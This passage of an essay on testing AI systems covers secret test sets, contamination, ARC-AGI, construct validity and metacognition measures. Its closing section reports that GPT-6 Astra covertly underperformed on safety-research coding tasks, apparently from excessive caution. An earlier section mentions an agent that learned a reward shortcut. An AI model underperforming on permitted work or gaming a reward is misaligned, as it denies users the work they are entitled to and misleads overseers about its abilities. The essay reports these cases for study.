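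The arithmetic problems written for GSM1k were new items of a known type. Evans's ANALOGY program had been given no examples of geometric analogies, so the task type was new to the program, but Evans knew the task type and designed the program solely for it.

Novelty depends on the system as well as the item. The best-known matrix test dates from 1938, so the developers of any current language model would have anticipated its format. A tester who wants a format that developers did not anticipate has to invent one, and it will be new only to systems finished before the test became known.

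How novel a test item must be depends on the faculty being tested. A new random string is enough for digit span. Tests of reasoning and learning need more novelty, because they are meant to show whether the system can cope without a practised method.

### What each way of withholding secures

Testers have several ways to keep items from a system, and each protects against something different.

| Method | What it secures | What it leaves open |
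|---|---|---|
| Private set | Items and answers stay off the public web | Practice on similar items, and leaks by people who have access |
| Items written after the training cut-off | The earlier training data cannot include the exact item | Near copies of older items, later rounds of training, web search |
| Generated items | There is no fixed list to leak | Training on the generator's output |
| Canary string | Developers can find the test files and filter them out | Developers who don't filter, and copies without the string |
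| Single use | Nobody can tune a system on earlier results | The cost of new items, and whether each set is equally hard |
| Third-party custody | The developer can't study the items or choose which results to publish | The custodian's own staff, funders and test procedure |

A canary string is a unique run of random characters that testers put in every file of a benchmark. It keeps the benchmark out of training data only if developers search for the string and remove the files that contain it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had a canary string, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of it had entered GPT-4's training data by mistake.

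Results are also easier to compare when a third party holds the test items. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, evaluates models on hidden items itself, partly because self-reported scores are based on different items and prompts. None of the six methods prevents a system from practicing on the same type of task, so even a tester who uses all six may be giving it new items of a very familiar kind.

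### How secret items get out

Testing a commercial model normally means sending the items to the company's computers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) therefore call one of their sets semi-private. They have not published it, but they have sent it through commercial interfaces and accept some risk of a leak. They reserve a fully private set for competition entries. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release about the latest winner, the winning system ran without internet access. The best-protected items can therefore test only systems that their owners are willing to hand over.

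ARC Prize relies on contracts and personal relationships with the companies to protect the semi-private set. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, these protections were not enough in June 2026, when ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules for the model required the company to retain users' data.

A benchmark's funder can also have access to its unpublished problems. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, expert-level mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, when earlier models had scored under 2 percent. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI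 had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was setting aside further problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. The two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computation, so this result isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer who has the problems can keep a promise not to train on them and still pick the version of a model that does best on them, or commission practice material on the same topics.

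Once a test's format is public, a developer can create practice material without seeing the secret items. It can pay contractors to write similar tasks and record how they solve them. It can also automate the work, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. A model invents puzzles in the public format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, most secret items may closely resemble at least one practice puzzle.

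### How a secret set wears out

Items can lose value even when nobody outside the testing team sees them, because every reported score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and an outside team knows nothing about the subject. It submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns the score of each. It then reverses all the answers on any sheet that scored below half, and combines the 100 sheets by taking the majority answer to each item. The combined sheet will get about 60 percent right.

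| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |
| 900 | 55% | 78% |

The majority vote does so well because it uses the earlier scores. Statisticians call a query adaptive if it depends on the answers to previous ones. After *k* adaptive queries on *n* items, the gap between the reported score and the true one can grow as √(*k*/*n*). If the team fixes all its queries in advance, the gap grows only as √((log *k*)/*n*). These expressions give rates of growth, not exact errors. Quadrupling the number of queries doubles the gap for adaptive queries, roughly as in the table between 100 and 400 sheets, but hardly changes it for fixed ones.

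In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set and the custodian has a hidden set of the same kind. When the developer submits a system, the custodian compares its scores on the two sets. If they differ by more than a threshold, the custodian reports the hidden score with random noise added. Otherwise, the custodian reports only the practice score, which the developer already knew. The developer therefore learns about the hidden set mainly when a system has fitted the practice set too closely. Adding noise without the comparison also helps, because the error then grows with about the fourth root of the number of queries instead of the square root.

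This remedy has two drawbacks for a cognitive battery. It requires a practice set that closely resembles the hidden one, but a tester who wants novel items has reason to make the two sets different. The noise it adds also makes the profile less precise, which is a problem when 100 items per faculty already leave the scores uncertain. Simpler precautions are to limit the number of submissions, round the reported scores, and decide the final ranking on a second set.

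The 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC Prize competition submitted 15,154 entries, and the running leaderboard used 120 semi-private puzzles. For these numbers √(*k*/*n*) is about 11. No score can be wrong by more than 1 (100 percentage points), so the theoretical bound guarantees nothing. The bound is too pessimistic here, because the average team made only about ten entries and mostly saw its own results. The organisers still scored the final entries on a separate set of 120 puzzles.

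In practice, reusing test sets has inflated scores much less than it could in the worst case. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, and they didn't. The researchers thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. A companion study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions compared running leaderboards with final results and found little sign of overfitting in most of them.

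Most developers try methods that ought to work anyway rather than trying to exploit the test, which probably explains these results. The evidence is less reassuring for a ten-faculty battery, because it has perhaps 100 items per faculty, while ImageNet has tens of thousands of test photographs. A profile also reports ten scores for each submission instead of one.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

One of the first hidden batteries for AI took its tasks from research on animals. In 2019 a team led from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for software agents that move around a simulated arena looking for food. The organisers published the arena and its objects, such as walls, ramps, movable boxes and transparent barriers. They also named ten categories of ability, from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning, but kept all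 900 tests secret.

Many of the tests adapted classic experiments. In a detour task, food lies behind a transparent barrier, and the agent has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. In a test of object permanence, food rolls out of sight, and the agent has to look for it where it disappeared. An agent that has only learned to approach visible food will fail both tests.

The best entries passed fewer than half of the tests. Researchers later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 agents, including the two best from the competition. This produced a capability profile with an unusual human baseline. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation, the children did much better at detours and object permanence, and both groups did badly at using tools.

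The layouts were new to the agents, and so were many of the task types unless the entrants had built practice versions. But the entrants knew the ten categories, could read decades of published animal experiments, and could follow their scores on a leaderboard. Success would therefore have been only partly developer-aware by Chollet's definition.

Most Animal-AI agents in 2019 learned only inside the arena, so their developers could list everything the agents had experienced. This gave the organisers an advantage that testers of language models have lost. The organisers later released the tests, so researchers could use them, but they were no longer held out.

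### ARC-AGI and the colour green

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, also dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so recalling another puzzle should not help much. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle.

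Both versions have public puzzles for practice as well as the semi-private and private sets. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores over time as a warning that the semi-private set may have been exposed. The gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly everything, so the warning is hard to interpret for the best models.

A model's reasoning gave a clearer sign of familiarity. ARC Prize (2025) gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as arrays of digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those digits in ARC's public files. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believed this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but could not say how much, or whether the developers had intended it.

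The colours are good evidence that the model had learned the format, but not that its training data included any private puzzle. The public puzzles had been online for six years, so a model trained on much of the web would probably have learned the colour code even if nobody had targeted the test. Chollet and colleagues call the result knowledge overfitting. A private set protects against recall of its items, but if the public set is very similar, a model trained on enough puzzles like the public ones needs little adaptation to solve the private ones.

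Some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can be solved without prior exposure. CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle is new to the network, but its designers knew the format and shaped the network for coloured grids.

By late 2026 neither version was hard for the leading systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Even the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0 and 61.4 percent on the semi-private sets, for two to four cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. In the 2026 competition, which used the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winner scored 91.25 percent, up from 24 percent a year earlier. *PotARCin* (2026)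 examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related ones, which these scores don't show.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take up to seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two of them probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

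The foundation also reversed the proportions of the sets, with only 25 public games against 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. It deliberately made the hidden games harder and gave them different mechanics. The public set is a demonstration, and the official leaderboard never uses it. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released software that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions.

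In an attempt to put developer-aware generalisation into practice, the official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for these games, whether through training on imitations or through a harness with built-in strategies. An early experiment supports this caution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

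A system's score on each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100 percent, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system takes. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more. The baseline was at first the second-best human player's action count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced it with more typical human play because the original baseline rewarded luck.

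| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

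The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The early scores were extremely low. A model that completed only the easy opening level of every game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would have scored 6.7 percent on each five-level game.

Much of the later difference between models comes from how they keep track of a game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The provider's own settings also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are general-purpose and available to all customers, but does not accept a harness that contains knowledge of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*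 reports that, with the provider's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

This steep rise could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and noted that the model had worked out equations for reflections on its own. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the secret games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on genre-specific data.

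Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56 percent, using a system built for these games. The hidden games are unlike the public ones, so this preparation must have carried over to unfamiliar mechanics. The high official scores therefore show that models can learn new games efficiently. They are weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation, because every developer has known since March what kind of game to expect. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

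### Whether any human task is still new in kind

One could argue that nothing a person can do is entirely new to a system trained on most public text. People have written rule books, manuals and forum posts about almost every activity they can describe. Test designers also limit novelty when they require tasks that ordinary people can solve without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that people are meant to finish in about 20 minutes, so the games are built from things everyone understands, such as objects, collisions and gravity. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move.

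The opposite answer is that a test can combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A designer can choose four of 50 game mechanics in 230,300 ways, even before deciding how they interact. When another Witness game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. Much of human work is also absent from public text. For example, a new employee learns how an office handles late invoices mostly by watching colleagues and making mistakes.

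Both answers seem right, but about different things. It would be hard to find a task with no familiar parts for a model or a person, since adults who take ARC-AGI-3 have usually played other games. But there are many tasks that a system can't solve with any procedure it has practised. Testers would do better to estimate how far a task is from those procedures than to call it new or not new. The comparison of program lengths in ARC-AGI-3 is a promising start, but it measures only how far the games are from each other. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure how far the games are from the training data, because the companies keep that data secret.

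### What secrecy costs

Secret items are hard to criticise. Ying and colleagues could find doubtful answers about social judgement because the benchmarks they examined were public. If the same questions had been in a private test, a wrong answer key would have lowered some models' scores and nobody outside the testing team could have objected. Outsiders also can't tell whether secret items favour one culture or one company's models.

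Human testing catches some of these problems. ARC-AGI-3 includes a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed it on their first attempt, so no game in the set is impossible. This check wouldn't detect a game that depends heavily on experience with video games. Publishing sample items would help outsiders judge the hidden ones only if the two were similar, and in ARC-AGI-3 they are deliberately different. Testers could also publish the pass rates of people and models on each hidden item. Outsiders could then identify items worth checking, such as one that strong models fail and weak ones pass, without seeing their text.

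The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues require goes further, since auditors can read the items under a confidentiality agreement. But it also means that more people could leak the items, and the public has to trust the auditors' judgement. A more open solution is to retire part of the set each year and publish it with every model's answers. Testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items in advance, so that anyone can later confirm the items are unchanged.

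For a battery meant to last, retirement is probably the best of these options, because it both exposes errors and limits reuse. But it delays criticism by a year or more and requires a steady supply of new items as hard as the old ones. Producing these items takes a lot of work. The ARC-AGI-3 team tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and ended up with 135.

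## Whether a task measures the faculty it is named for

A tester learns little from an item that measures the wrong thing, even if the item has been kept secret. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways this happens: construct underrepresentation, where a test covers too little of the construct it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores.

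A memory task that consists only of digit strings is an example of underrepresentation. A system could repeat every string perfectly and still remember nothing the next day. Construct-irrelevant variance can lower a score or raise it. If a reasoning task requires answers in JSON, a strict data format, a model that reasons correctly but leaves out a bracket gets no credit. A model can also score well on a multiple-choice task without reasoning if the right option is usually the longest. Contamination is another source of this variance, since it raises scores for a reason unrelated to the faculty.

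### What 445 benchmark papers report

Both problems are common in AI research, according to the review by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those and kept 445. They answered a fixed list of questions for each paper about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

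| What the benchmark or its paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Treats that ability as a composite of several others | 61.2% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Requires a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers | 21.1% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
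| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) concerned abilities whose meaning is contested. The figure for evidence of validity is probably too high, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who judged the same 46 papers had an average agreement of .52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

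Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. For a cognitive battery, measuring only the named ability is the hardest of these. They suggest testing the other skills a task requires separately, so that a tester can tell a model that can't reason from one that can't produce the required answer format.

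They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Its creators described it as a probe of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also requires careful reading and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues would rate how much of each skill each problem requires. They would also let a model answer with an expression such as 17 × 24 and have the scoring software calculate the result, so that a multiplication error would not count against reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning.

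### Misunderstood instructions

Reading, calculating and formatting are auxiliary demands, meaning things a task requires besides the target ability. Almost every task also requires understanding the instructions. Psychologists usually check for this understanding with a practice round, but a language model that has misunderstood the instructions rarely reports the misunderstanding.

The n-back task shows how much this can matter. The test-taker sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* positions earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "k, a, k" is a match. Psychologists use the task to measure working memory because people have to keep updating a mental list. Dongyu Gong and two colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5 and saw performance fall sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded in 2024 that the model had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar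 to people's.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, doubted this. They had each model name the earlier letter and say whether it matched the current one, because the letter a model names shows which task it is doing. Each test began with instructions and a complete worked example. The table shows how often three of their eight models named the right letter.

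| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back task, Qwen nearly always named the letter just before the current one, so it was doing 1-back almost perfectly. A psychologist who saw a person do this would explain the task again rather than record a poor memory. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, started with 2-back and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. Hu and Lewis then planted 1-back answers in its earlier replies, and the more they planted, the more it gave 1-back answers.

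A system that fails a working-memory task because it drifts from the instructions does not obviously have weak working memory. Scoring the failure as one of working memory would make little difference in the DeepMind protocol, where working memory and keeping to a goal both come under executive functions. In a profile with a separate row for working memory, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, the weakness would appear in the wrong row.

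Even a model that understands the task can score higher with better preparation. In 10-back, Llama named the right letter 57 percent of the time, but 72 percent when Hu and Lewis first showed it worked examples of every level from 1-back up.

Misunderstanding does not explain every failure. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not mislead it. A model's answers best fitted the wrong version of the task in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or beyond.

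Performance still fell as the distance grew. Gong measured it with d′ (d-prime), which indicates how well a test-taker tells matches from non-matches, regardless of any bias toward one answer. A model that says "match" to 84 percent of true matches and 16 percent of non-matches has a d′ of 2, and one that says it equally often to both has a d′ of 0. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back, so these models do have difficulty with longer distances, on top of any trouble with instructions. They are all far behind the leading systems of late 2026, which may have neither problem.

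### Passing by another route

Hu and Lewis also tried an answer format in which the model lists the last *n* letters before making any comparison. Even the weakest models improved a lot. Hu and Lewis report this only for comparison, because people doing the task have no time to recite the list. A model that recites the list can copy it from its previous answer and add a letter. Succeeding this way would satisfy someone who wants a system to track items in a long document, but it is poor evidence that the system can hold information without writing it down.

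The testers knew about the other route here because they had built it. Shortcuts that nobody notices are more dangerous. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have discovered this from its scores on levels with the coin in the same place.

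Testers can keep a shortcut from inflating a score by adding items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to every false-belief story in a battery is the place the story mentions first. A model that always names the first place will score 100 percent. The tester can add an equal number of stories in which the character watches the object being moved, so that the right answer is the second place. The model will get all of these wrong, and its overall score will fall to 50 percent, which is fairer for a system that ignores what the characters know.

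### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a sentence still knows the grammar of the language. The distinction suggests that a model may have an ability even if it scores low on a test of it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* provides some evidence for this, reporting that models often choose the wrong option even when their internal representations encode the right one.

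Gong found something similar in the n-back task. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match a neighbour of the target rather than the target. At 2-back, the models wrongly labelled 79 percent of nearby lures as matches, but only 4 percent of other non-matches. Gong measured how well the models' "match" scores separated true matches from lures using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen lure. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median at 2-back was only 0.63. Gong then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to make the same distinction. Its median AUC was 1.00, so the information needed to identify the matching letter was present in the models, but their answers mostly did not reflect it.

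Gong also intervened directly by removing half of the information about which letters stood in the non-target positions. This raised the d′ of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 1.60 to 3.38 at 3-back, which was better than it had done unaided at 2-back. One possible interpretation is that the model already had the competence for 3-back.

The objection is that this reasoning can excuse any failure, because there is nearly always some condition under which a system would have succeeded, and a defender can keep looking until one turns up. Gong's intervention illustrates the danger. It has to spare the target letter, so applying it requires knowing which letter that is, and identifying the letter is a large part of the task. Gong therefore uses the intervention only to identify the cause of the errors. The probe also had help, since it was trained on examples labelled with the right answers.

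A researcher can still test a claim of hidden competence by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it without giving away any of the answer, and checking that scores rise only on the affected items. By this standard, the evidence from Hu and Lewis is mixed. They gave Qwen 1.5 14B up to ten short practice sequences with corrections, and it never got two in a row right. They take this as further proof that it had misunderstood the task, but a model that understood the task and couldn't look back two letters would have failed in the same way. The recital format is better evidence, because it shows that weak models could often find the right letter once the format made explicit what to look for.

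Testers who excuse a failure because the format was awkward should also discount a pass that depended on a convenient format. Otherwise, the distinction between competence and performance favours the machine. A buyer mostly needs to know about performance anyway, as long as the test conditions resemble those of the job.

### When the format matters more than the faculty

Testers can use the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959, to estimate how much a format contributes to scores. It requires at least two abilities and at least two methods of measuring each. Scores for the same ability should correlate strongly across methods, and more strongly than scores for different abilities measured by the same method.

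Suppose testers measure attention and reasoning in a large group of models, using multiple-choice and open-response items for both. These invented correlations would be bad news:

| | Attention, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Attention, open response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | .70 | | |
| Attention, open response | .40 | .30 | |
| Reasoning, open response | .30 | .40 | .70 |

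If two tests of the same faculty in different formats correlate at .40, while two tests of different faculties in the same format correlate at .70, then format affects scores more than faculty does. A model's score on multiple-choice attention items would predict its multiple-choice reasoning score better than its attention score in the other format.

Tests that share neither faculty nor format correlate at .30, so about 30 percent of the variation in scores comes from something common to all four tests, such as general ability. Sharing a faculty adds .10 to the correlation and sharing a format adds .40, so faculties account for about 10 percent of the variation and formats for about 40 percent. The remaining 20 percent is measurement error and peculiarities of single tests. If the battery tests attention only with multiple choice and reasoning only with open responses, the common part cancels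 out of the gap between a model's two scores. Faculties then account for 14 percent of the variation in that gap and formats for 57 percent. A profile showing strong attention and weak reasoning would therefore mostly reflect that the model is better at multiple choice than at open responses.

If instead both faculties have equal shares of both formats, the effect of the formats cancels out when the testers subtract one faculty score from the other. The faculties then account for half of the variation in the gap. Burnell and colleagues require several formats for each faculty, but the effect cancels out only if the mix is the same for every faculty. That is difficult to arrange when some faculties, such as perception, suit certain formats much better than others.

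The method also requires formats that really differ and many models from which to calculate the correlations. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2 percent of papers did even part of this by comparing their benchmark with others for similar abilities. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* that even trivial changes to a prompt's wording, which preserved its meaning, considerably altered the results of methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge.

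### Metacognition and the problem of accuracy

Metacognition, for example, can be hard to separate from other faculties. A student who suspects an exam answer is wrong is monitoring their own thinking, and if they go back to check the answer, they are also controlling their thinking.

Checking whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones tests monitoring better than the calibration score in *AwarenessBench* does. Suppose a model gives its three right answers confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and its two wrong answers 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that rates every answer at 60 gets 0.5, because a tie counts as half.

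This measure has its own flaw, which is that it depends on how accurate the model is. Imagine three systems that choose between two options on the basis of noisy internal evidence. Each reports the strength of its evidence exactly, so all three monitor themselves perfectly. They differ only in how clear the evidence is. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results are as follows:

| d′ of the answers | Accuracy | AUC of the confidence ratings |
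|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The third system's errors nearly all occur when its evidence is very weak, so they get low ratings and are easy to tell from its right answers. The first system often has moderately strong evidence for the wrong option. A battery that used the plain AUC as its metacognition score would rank these systems by their knowledge or reasoning.

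In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction. They calculate meta-d′, the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divide it by the d′ of the answers. Suppose a system is right 84 percent of the time, which gives a d′ of 2, but its ratings have an AUC of 0.66. A perfect self-monitor would have that AUC with a d′ of 1, so the ratio is about one half. All three systems in the table have a ratio of 1.

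The correction assumes choices between two options and questions of similar difficulty. Most tests for language models mix easy and hard questions, so a model can get a high AUC by giving low confidence ratings to anything that looks obscure, which an outsider could also do. Testers can check for this by asking a second model how likely the first is to be right. If the second model's predictions are just as good, the first model's ratings are no evidence of self-knowledge.

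AUC is almost useless for very accurate models. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right has only two wrong answers to compare with the rest. With so many choices unsettled, modest labels seem wise. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) offers five measures of how well confidence matches correctness and states in its subtitle that they are not a validated metacognition scale.

### The Kaggle contest and GAUGE

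Metacognition was one of the five faculties in the contest that Burnell and colleagues announced along with their protocol. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design a test and try it on a range of leading models on Kaggle's platform. The prize fund was $200,000, with $10,000 each for the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 each for the four best overall. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, an entrant's account (Lothian, 2026), describes the contest's premise as being that general benchmarks fail to separate recall from reasoning. Entrants could write tasks in a month, but hardly had time to collect the kind of evidence that Campbell and Fiske called for.

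One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test by Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V. Their employer, Eros Innovation, describes it in the press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). In GAUGE, a model answers questions about mathematics, logic and facts over several turns. The test measures how accurately the model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when unsure, for instance by declining to answer, and whether its confidence and its decisions are connected. The researchers tested eight models from four families, but the press release gives no scores.

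The link between a model's confidence and its decisions is worth measuring, because a model might give low confidence ratings to most of its wrong answers and still submit every one. It would have an excellent AUC, but the user would be no better off. However, how often a model declines to answer also depends on its caution. If a developer trains one of two equally self-aware models to refuse whenever it is unsure, that model will decline more often. Burnell and colleagues leave such tendencies out of the profile.

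Varying the penalty for a wrong answer can separate control from habitual caution. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50 percent when *c* is 1, 75 percent when *c* is 3 and 90 percent when *c* is 9. A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer will decline more often as *c* rises, while a habitually cautious one will decline equally often at every value of *c*.

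Another entrant, zxsimon, argues in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* for using bets of this kind instead of stated confidence, because a stated number may be a by-product of training with no influence on what the model does next. A bet shows the confidence a model acts on only if the model is rational, risk-neutral and trying to maximise its expected winnings. These conditions are auxiliary demands too. If a model declines a bet at 80 percent confidence because it is loss-averse, the tester will wrongly conclude that its confidence was below 75 percent. Hou and colleagues also use wagers in *CogBattery*.

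Turn Bench, which won a track prize for zxsimon and a partner, tests executive functions with simple games. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or takes several turns to build a farm, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku called its investment in a farm that could no longer be finished in time "a critical mistake", but kept building it. In another set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but re-tested worse ones for about ten more turns, by which time the rules had changed.

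Failures like these do look like failures of flexibility and planning. The farm games also end as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, so later slips in arithmetic don't count against it. However, only five people tried the games, which they found trivial, and a low score could still have several causes. The winners acknowledge that they have not shown that the test's results stay stable when the prompt changes, or that they carry over to real work.

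*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed a grand-prize entry other than GAUGE as "blatant AI slop". The piece neither names the entry nor examines its tasks. An AI-written test could still be valid, so the complaint is more about the judging than about what the entry measures.

The contest was intended partly to produce open-source results, according to a summary of a talk about Kaggle's evaluation work on the conference site AI Engineer. Other researchers can then check and improve the winning designs. But developers can read the same material, so a held-out battery that adopts these designs will need new items.

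### Effort and recognising a test

All of these checks assume that the system is trying. If it isn't, a low score reflects a lack of effort rather than the faculty. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded parts of coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically hiding its abilities and considered excessive caution the most likely explanation.

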